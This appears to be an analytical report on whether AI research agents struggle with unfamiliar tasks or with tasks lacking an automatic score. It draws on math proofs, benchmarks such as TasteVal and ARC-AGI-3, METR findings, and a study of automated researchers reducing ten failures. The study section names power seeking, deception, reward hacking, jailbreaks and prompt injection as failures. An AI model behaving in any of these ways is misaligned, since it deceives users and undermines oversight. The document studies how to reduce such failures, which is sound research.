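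In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) explains that a paper from October 2024 by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build a singular solution in stages. Each stage adds a small, rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more extreme while keeping the force under control. The mathematicians Alpöge and Buckmaster had used a variant of this strategy, with a lot of help from AI, to solve the problem for simpler equations, and Tao thought it very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. Earlier work on similar equations had needed a force that was not fully smooth, Tao (2026) noted on Mastodon.

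How much OpenAI's result owes to this line of work is disputed. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged the company took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one, and that OpenAI denied the allegations. For measuring task novelty, the question is whether anyone gave the agents a hint, because knowing which of several published strategies works can turn an open search into a long but well-defined calculation.

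Judging the method from OpenAI's written proof could also mislead. The company released a second version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two versions do not correspond. The Lean version establishes that the theorem is true, but the ideas behind that proof have to be extracted from the code.

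The agents also searched on a scale no human group could match. Live Science reports that they took 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent if all 10,000 ran throughout. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and verifying the proof with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove the stronger result that singularities can form with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows "one of the expected paths". A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts knew this plan but had not been able to carry it out.

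### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said Claude did this "drawing on extensive prior research".

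In one episode from that attempt, Claude seems to have done more than apply a recipe. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of a sub-agent that another copy of Claude had told to develop a particular idea. The sub-agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. It made no network calls in its three and a half hours of work, so it did not look the route up online.

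In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had worked on with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert and a model produced the proof together, it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do alone.

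Judging how new the methods are will take time, because the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Many of them seem to come from the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to other fields. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who similarly said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

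A proof can build on existing theory without being routine. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, concludes that the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. The proof seems to deserve at least a 2 on the task rubric's 0-to-3 scale for methods, where a 2 means known techniques in a new combination.

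People could trust the result only because software checked it, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. If a research agent wrote an argument of that length about scalable oversight, there would be no such checker for it.

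### VP ≠ VNP and the problem of selection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The theorem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To compute the permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. Fast methods for computing the determinant have existed for centuries. The proofs show that no fast method exists for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any power of the table's size.

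Both proofs come with Lean versions. It is not yet clear how far their methods depart from earlier work. Two companies had proofs at almost the same time, which suggests that more than one strong model could prove the result, either because the necessary ideas were already in the literature or because the models had become good enough to supply them.

Before the autumn, one could plausibly argue that AI mathematics stayed close to the literature. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) sorted the advances up to then into new applications of known techniques and counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove. François Charton, an engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World that language models are good at finding similar problems and proofs in past work. The Navier–Stokes result fits this description fairly well, since it is a counterexample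 and a strategy for it had already been published. The Riemann proof fits less well, although it may turn out to be a very long chain of known techniques.

These theorems are also selected successes. Estimating how performance changes with familiarity requires data on failures too, and companies seldom list the problems their models made no progress on. An older project did report all its attempts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. If someone had rated the problems for familiarity and difficulty beforehand, the results would have tested the familiarity view directly.

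Expert opinion would be a poor substitute for measured difficulty in such a test. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Training on similar tasks probably explains part of these successes. Mathematics has an enormous written record, and computers can check proofs, so developers can give models almost unlimited practice at proving theorems. A theorem can be new to a model even when proving theorems is the model's most familiar kind of task. Williams suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

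### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the goal and the rules, and then win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading AI models scored under 1%. The games' difficulty for people can't explain this gap, so the benchmark was some of the best evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar tasks.

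By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so almost 30 points depended on the software around the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the rise is unlikely to have come from one company's special preparation.

The change has two possible explanations. Models may have become better at exploring and learning rules in general, which would support the transfer view. Or the games may have become familiar. The foundation publishes some games and keeps others private, so the private ones are strictly unpublished tasks. But any developer can study the public games and generate thousands of similar ones for reinforcement learning. For a model trained this way, the private games would be new examples of a familiar kind of task.

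Scores on an earlier version of the test rose in the same way. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Models that were improving quickly on ARC-AGI-2 scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, though one might have expected them to do reasonably well if general skill had caused the rise. This favours the second reading, but exploring a game requires abilities that a static puzzle does not. A fairer test would use a new kind of game that is easy for people and was made after the current models were finished. If those models scored close to 70% on their first attempt, practice on similar games could hardly explain the score.

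Either way, performance went from near-total failure to a good score in eight months. This is encouraging for alignment research only where developers can build the practice tasks.

### Fields where AI finds more and fields where it does not

Public data up to August 2026 show a more uneven pattern of AI discoveries than we would expect if familiarity decided where they occur. In that case, they should be most common where the written record is richest. Reports of security flaws rose steeply. The cryptographic library OpenSSL, for example, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, at least 18 of them found with AI. Mathematics probably sped up too, though the evidence was weaker before the autumn proofs. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but the count is weak evidence of their value.

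Progress in making well-known programs faster or stronger had not clearly accelerated. One example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Agents had contributed five improvements, but the overall pace of progress had not clearly changed. On the familiarity view, agents should do very well in this contest, because its code, records and past tricks are all online.

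One explanation is that people spend far more on searching for security flaws with AI than on speedruns. Another is that some kinds of problem are harder for language models, because of how developers trained them or because promising solutions are rarer and more expensive to test. Companies may also keep their best training improvements secret, which would make progress in AI research look slower than it is. Finally, some fields keep better records of their discoveries.

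Another disadvantage of a long-running contest is that people have already found the easy improvements. A large program that nobody has searched carefully may contain many flaws of a well-known type. Nobody has found these particular flaws before, but the method for finding them is standard, so agents can quickly make many discoveries without moving far from their training data. Alignment research probably includes some similar opportunities, such as untested combinations of known training methods and known failures. Measuring how far agents can go beyond these would require comparing fields after adjusting for how much people spent on the search and how much was left to find.

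## Whether the obstacle is newness or the lack of a score

Agents have done well at reducing sycophancy, a familiar task with an automatic score. They have done poorly on questions from unpublished papers, which were new and needed the papers' authors to judge the answers. Either difference could explain the results, so we can't use this comparison to decide between the familiarity view and the verification view.

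Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of known, scored tasks and 20% of new, unscored ones. The drop of 60 percentage points might come entirely from newness, entirely from the lack of a score, or partly from each. The two might also have little effect separately but a large one together. To distinguish these possibilities, evaluators also need results on new tasks with a score and known tasks without one.

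Tasks that are both new to a model and scored by an agreed metric are rare for practical reasons. Researchers usually agree on a metric only after working on a problem for some time, and by then their papers and code are in the training data. The easiest way for an evaluator to get a new question is to take one from an unpublished paper, whose authors are then the natural judges.

### New tasks with a score

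*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of eight new AI research tasks that a program can score. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret. No solution to these tasks could exist online, and a solution copied from a similar problem could not score highly. The topics include choosing pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. In a published example that is not one of the eight, the agent selects 500 million tokens of training text from a messy, nine-language pool ten times that size. A fixed program then trains a small model on the selection and measures how well the model predicts other text.

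The benchmark measures experimental taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. The coding agent always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. After each submission, the model receives a score on validation data, which resemble the hidden test data. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor or after five days, whichever comes first.

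Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

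The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a given score divided by the model's time to reach it, where the score is the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert ends at 1.0 after the full 40 hours and a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends at 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

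The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means it needed less than half the experts' computing time, and an average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ greatly between them. Even so, its lower end is above 1, which is hard to reconcile with the view that agents are reliable only where the corpus contains a solution.

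However, the tasks may have been new only in some respects. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access classify 540 of the models' official submissions. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published components, and some changed a component's structure. None contained a component missing from the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the strongest runs. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% following a recipe, 72% combining components and 8% changing a component. Good results on these tasks therefore seem to need no more than a 2 on the task rubric's scale for methods.

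InnovationEval also gave agents a new problem with a score, and they fell well short of the published method. Its target was a successful discovery, while TasteVal's was the best result a few experts could get with 40 hours of computing. TasteVal also rewards speed more than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months. The slower trend is probably more relevant to open problems, where nobody has reached the goal yet.

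### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn also made "messy" versions of four tasks. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how to compute it, and removed its access to the validation data. The tasks were otherwise the same, so the messy versions were as new to the model as the originals.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it | Share that remained (95% interval) |
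|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier. Both intervals include 100%, so four tasks are too few to rule out that hiding the score made no difference. The experts had the score in both comparisons, so the figures understate how well the models would compare with people who worked without it.

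In almost every run, the models responded by building their own test. Opus 5.0 often assembled one from public data that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the real score poorly. An agent can therefore replace some of the missing feedback itself, and the newer model seems to have been better at it. But these tasks still had a right answer that a program could compute, which many open-ended questions lack.

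Having a score did not make the models good judges of evidence either. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update

METR's main measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time a human expert typically needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models are rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update, which adds much longer tasks, shows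 some capabilities still growing exponentially.

The rate at which METR's time horizons grow is more certain than the length of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

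In the same update, the models did worse on work without clear and fast feedback. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both reports can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

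The philosophy result is more informative about the cause. Models are trained on a great deal of philosophy, so a lack of relevant material probably doesn't explain the result, which fits the verification view better. But the particular arguments may still have been new to the models. Designing an evaluation is usually both new and open-ended, so poor results there fit either view.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models have improved on hard-to-score tasks too, but the rate of improvement is harder to determine. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

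### Studies in each of the four cases

Some benchmarks use agreement with human judgments in place of a score. In TASTE, for example, Anthropic compares models' preferences between safety research proposals with experienced researchers' preferences. Including TASTE, the main studies so far fall into the four cases as follows.

| Case | Studies | Results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and scored | Automated alignment researchers on sycophancy and other known failures; SWE-bench Verified | Strong, though memory inflated some scores | Plentiful |
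| New and scored | TasteVal; InnovationEval; ResearchGym; the proofs of autumn 2026 | Mixed: ahead of experts on TasteVal and in some mathematics, behind the published methods elsewhere | Moderate, with few tasks per study |
| Known and open-ended | Rating the novelty of older conference papers; perhaps METR's philosophical arguments | Weak | Thin |
| New and open-ended | Shadow evaluations; follow-ups to scientists' own papers; METR's evaluation design; TASTE | Mostly weak | Several small studies |

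Results for new, scored tasks vary too much for newness alone to determine them. ResearchGym's agent ran on a model from 2025, which may explain some of this variation. The proofs are also selected successes, and they were produced with far more computing power than any of the benchmarks allow.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on known, open-ended tasks. The best example of such a task is RINoBench, where models graded the novelty of papers from 2022 and 2023, and their grades were no closer to the reviewers' grades than a constant answer would have been. Newer models seem to recognise many of the papers. If the graders did too, knowing the material did not give them good judgement, which favours the verification view. But familiarity may have hurt them here, because an idea that was original in 2022 looks ordinary to a model trained on later work.

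Grading an idea is also only a small part of research. None of these studies has an agent carry out a whole open-ended project on a question whose answer was in its training corpus. Evaluators could test this by repeating a shadow evaluation with a paper from several years ago and the same kind of expert review.

### Whether gains on scored tasks reach real research

Research inside an AI company mixes all four kinds of task. If skill at scored tasks were useless outside benchmarks, better agents should not noticeably speed up that research.

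METR looked for this effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

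The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

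Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work this would require agents to do. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 2, it has made research 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents were infinitely fast, they would have to take over at least 1 − 1/1.8, or about 44%, of the work to achieve that. The calculation treats research as a fixed list of jobs, while agents may also run experiments that people would never have tried. Still, an effect of this size suggests that agents are helping with a large part of the work.

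That part could consist mostly of scored tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If Anthropic divides the work similarly, agents could double the pace without being good at open-ended research. METR also measured improvement on well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work. Progress on benchmarks could double without progress on alignment doubling too.

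Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of it. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the private case is stronger than the published one. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings.

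According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The inference failures are hard to explain by the lack of a score alone, because engineers can usually test such code for speed and correctness. The agents may fail because the tasks are complex, or because the code looks little like anything public.

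According to Newsroom America, the second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), found that models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that METR-style time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because evaluators need to score them mechanically.

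Naam did not have METR results for these models, so he estimated their horizons from scores on a general capabilities index. Critics have questioned that index and asked whether some of the internal tasks were impossible. Employees' tasks differ from METR's in how people judge success, but they are also less familiar because they depend on private code and unwritten context. A gap of this kind is good evidence that scored benchmarks overstate usefulness, but it does not show why.

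### How newness and missing scores are linked

One reply is that newness and the lack of a score are the same obstacle, because a new field lacks agreed measures. Before anyone could score sycophancy, researchers had to define it, write test questions and check that the questions captured the behaviour they cared about. Little of this work has been done in a young field, which leaves its problems both unfamiliar and without a score.

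The lack of a score can also make a task less familiar, because developers cannot easily train models on it with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that is also scored automatically, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch suggests that developers may have neglected its setup, where models have no external tools, in recent reinforcement learning, though there were too few older results to be sure. If that is right, a score matters partly because it lets developers train models on the task beforehand.

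The link between newness and the lack of a score is only a tendency. A mathematician can state an entirely new theorem and still check its proof by existing rules. Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries without agreeing on how to score an answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who worry more about unreliable checks than about newness, could add that more published work on a question does not guarantee that people can judge the answers.

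What to build depends on whether the obstacle is newness or the lack of a score. If agents do badly on new problems mainly because those problems have no score, good benchmarks for problems such as scalable oversight would make agents much more useful there. If agents do badly on new problems even with a score, they would still need new ideas from people. If the main problem is that nobody can judge the result, a convenient but wrong metric could make things worse, because agents would optimise it.

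### An experiment that varies both

An experiment could vary newness and scoring independently on the same tasks. Researchers would choose recent research problems that have a trustworthy score and train two copies of an open model, one on data that includes the solutions and one on data that excludes them, even in paraphrase. Each copy would attempt every task twice in separate runs, once with access to the score and once without. Evaluators would use the score to measure success in all four conditions, so they would not have to rely on human opinion.

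The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Agent sees the score | Agent does not see the score |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions in the corpus | 80% | 60% |
| Solutions removed | 65% | 20% |

Suppose newness lowers a model's performance by 15 points when a score is available, and hiding the score lowers it by 20 points on known tasks. Suppose also that the two together lower it by 60 points, which is 25 more than the sum of the separate drops. An excess like this would support the reply that the obstacles are linked, since each makes the other worse. If newness lowered performance by about the same amount with or without a score, and hiding the score had little effect, that would favor the familiarity view. The verification view predicts a large drop from hiding the score and a small one from newness.

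The experiment would take a lot of work. With separate tasks in each condition, researchers would need about 100 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point excess at the usual 5% significance level. Reusing the same tasks in all four conditions would reduce that number, but how much depends on how consistent the agents are. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and implementing each of their eight tasks, before any expert attempted them.

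In a cheaper version for closed models, evaluators would give the agent the relevant papers in half of the runs. This would test what the agent can do with material it reads during the task, which may differ from what it can do with material it learned in training. They would also need problems from after the model's training cutoff, or the agent might already know the solutions in the runs without papers.

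Hiding a score from the agent doesn't test whether people can judge its work without one, which is also part of the verification view. To test this, experts could review the finished work without seeing the score, and the evaluators could count how often the experts approve results that the score shows to be wrong. Comparing that rate for known and new problems would show whether newness also makes bad research harder to catch.

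## What results on known alignment failures say about open alignment research

Until someone runs an experiment like that, forecasts about open alignment problems must rely on studies of problems that researchers already know how to measure. The most detailed is the August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers (AARs) by Chen and colleagues, which covers sycophancy and nine other failures. They first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the results better.

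### Ten measurable failures

For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. They kept a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, so every task had room for improvement.

Each run started with a literature review, in which four agents searched the web and wrote an entry for each relevant method, with the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. Five AARs then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the review and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. A monitoring model read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or text written by a stronger model. The AAR then trained the target model, and a separate program scored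 the result.

The score on a benchmark *b* is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on them. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it leaves any one benchmark no better than before, its overall score is zero.

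The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held back a benchmark from the AARs.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed | What the held-out benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% | New data, with a user who pushes back over several turns |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | Science questions |
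| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% | A different privacy regulation |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
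| Jailbreaks | Obeying harmful requests in disguise | 67% | An unseen type of jailbreak |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false | 82% | A new incentive to deceive |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the real goal | 96% | Choices in text adventures |

The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The AARs' methods also did better than the untrained model on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judging model scores the replies. When the AARs had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot.

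Chen and colleagues report that the improvements came with lower scores on a test of following instructions. Scores fell for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be noise. The check on general abilities rejected a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

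Chen and colleagues compared the AARs with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team implemented the ideas and trained the target models with three random seeds each. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

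The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, but the human researchers had to get a method right on the first attempt, without seeing any scores. A method scored zero if it failed any one benchmark. The AARs tried about 150 methods per failure, and the paper reports the best. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement noise above the true value.

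The AARs needed an average of 6.4 hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea, so their advantage seems to have come from iteration rather than better first ideas. The comparison would be fairer if the human researchers could also revise their methods after seeing results.

For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AARs closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. A chart in the paper suggests that the 85% is an average over the AARs' best ideas, while the 20% is an average over all the human ideas. If so, the best human idea probably did better than 20%.

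Chen and colleagues interpret the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

They also tested whether AARs benefit from human direction. In 30 runs, an AAR started from one researcher's idea, and in another 30 it chose its own. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that AARs can choose a training method without help once someone has defined the failure, picked the benchmarks and written the rules.

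### How familiar the solutions were

Nearly all of the AARs' methods for sycophancy (98%) built on the same published approach, and deception may have been almost as familiar. The best human idea and the best AAR method for deception were both built around training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The researcher's proposal cites a 2025 paper that had already tried this kind of training on Gemma-2-2B, the same model the AARs were training, to reduce sycophancy, a closely related failure. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 48.9% to about 62%.

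Without the literature review, the AARs' sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% in single runs, which is weak evidence that they depended on published work. In a separate comparison that tested hiding the agents' results from each other, the complete system scored only 23.3%. If the complete system was set up the same way in both comparisons, its score can vary by about six points from run to run.

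When Chen and colleagues made AARs discard conventional proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. Judges of novelty are unreliable, so these scores are only a rough guide. On the benchmarks, the more novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

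Forcing the AARs away from the standard recipe did not lower their scores. At least for these two failures, this counts against the strict familiarity view that AARs can succeed only by following that recipe. But the result does not show that AARs can succeed without published methods, because a method that is unusual for sycophancy can still consist of standard techniques.

Comparing the ten failures does not help test the familiarity view either, because all ten were well studied and nobody rated how familiar each was to Claude Opus 4.8. Sycophancy had the lowest score, although a recipe for it had been available since 2023. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so a higher percentage does not mean that the AARs knew more about a failure.

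### What a held-out benchmark tests

A held-out benchmark is new to the AAR in one sense, because the AAR cannot see it or optimise for it. But it tests the small model that the AAR trained, not the AAR's ability to handle an unfamiliar problem. For prompt injection, the AARs worked with text-prompt benchmarks, and the held-out benchmark used an agent with tools. A good result on the held-out benchmark means that the small model learned something more general than how to handle one format.

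A held-out benchmark measures whether a fix generalises, not whether the problem was new. An AAR could copy the 2023 sycophancy recipe unchanged and do well on the held-out benchmark because the recipe works, while another AAR could invent an original method that overfits the visible benchmarks and fails on the held-out one.

The held-out benchmarks were also public. The one for prompt injection dates from 2024, so Claude Opus 4.8's training corpus may well include papers about it. For power seeking and privacy, Chen and colleagues held out another part of the benchmark the AARs were already optimising for, which tests generalisation less well than a different data set would.

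To test how an AAR handles a new problem, evaluators would need a failure discovered after its training cutoff. Chen and colleagues suggest, for another purpose, a tool that could help. Given a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure, it would automatically build an evaluation that reliably brings out the behaviour. An AAR could then be scored on a problem that was new to it. Evaluators should first try the existing recipes, because if ordinary preference training fixes the new failure, solving it needs only standard methods.

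### An open problem with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it, a problem closer to open alignment research. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved their methods over many rounds. They outperformed human researchers, and Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

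Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Experiments on it can have a score because the experimenters know the correct answers and hide them from the strong model during training. The usual measure, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, is

gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

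Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the strong model would get 90% after training on correct answers, and it gets 84% after training on the weak model's answers. The strong model has then recovered 24 of the 30 percentage points, or 80% of the gap.

In the situation that worries researchers, people are the weak supervisor and nobody has the correct answers, so nobody can compute this number. The agents' success shows that they can make progress on an unsolved question when someone else can score each attempt. Whether this success helps with the real problem depends on how well their methods work where the agents had no score to guide them. A method might, for example, rely on the weak model's mistakes being fairly random, but people's mistakes about superhuman work could all lean the same way.

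In one experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

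This is good evidence that AARs could be useful on commercial models. But the two models were close in ability, Petri provided the score, and people can already describe and recognise the ten failures. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, which leaves an AAR with nothing to optimise.

### Predicting the experiments in four safety papers

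Agents working on an open question would have to plan research as well as improve a score. To test planning, researchers hid most of the experiments in four recent AI safety papers and asked seven models to predict them. They gave each model the main finding and allowed it up to 64 proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment. A match required the same manipulation and a comparable measurement, but not a prediction of the result.

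| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Highest average for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
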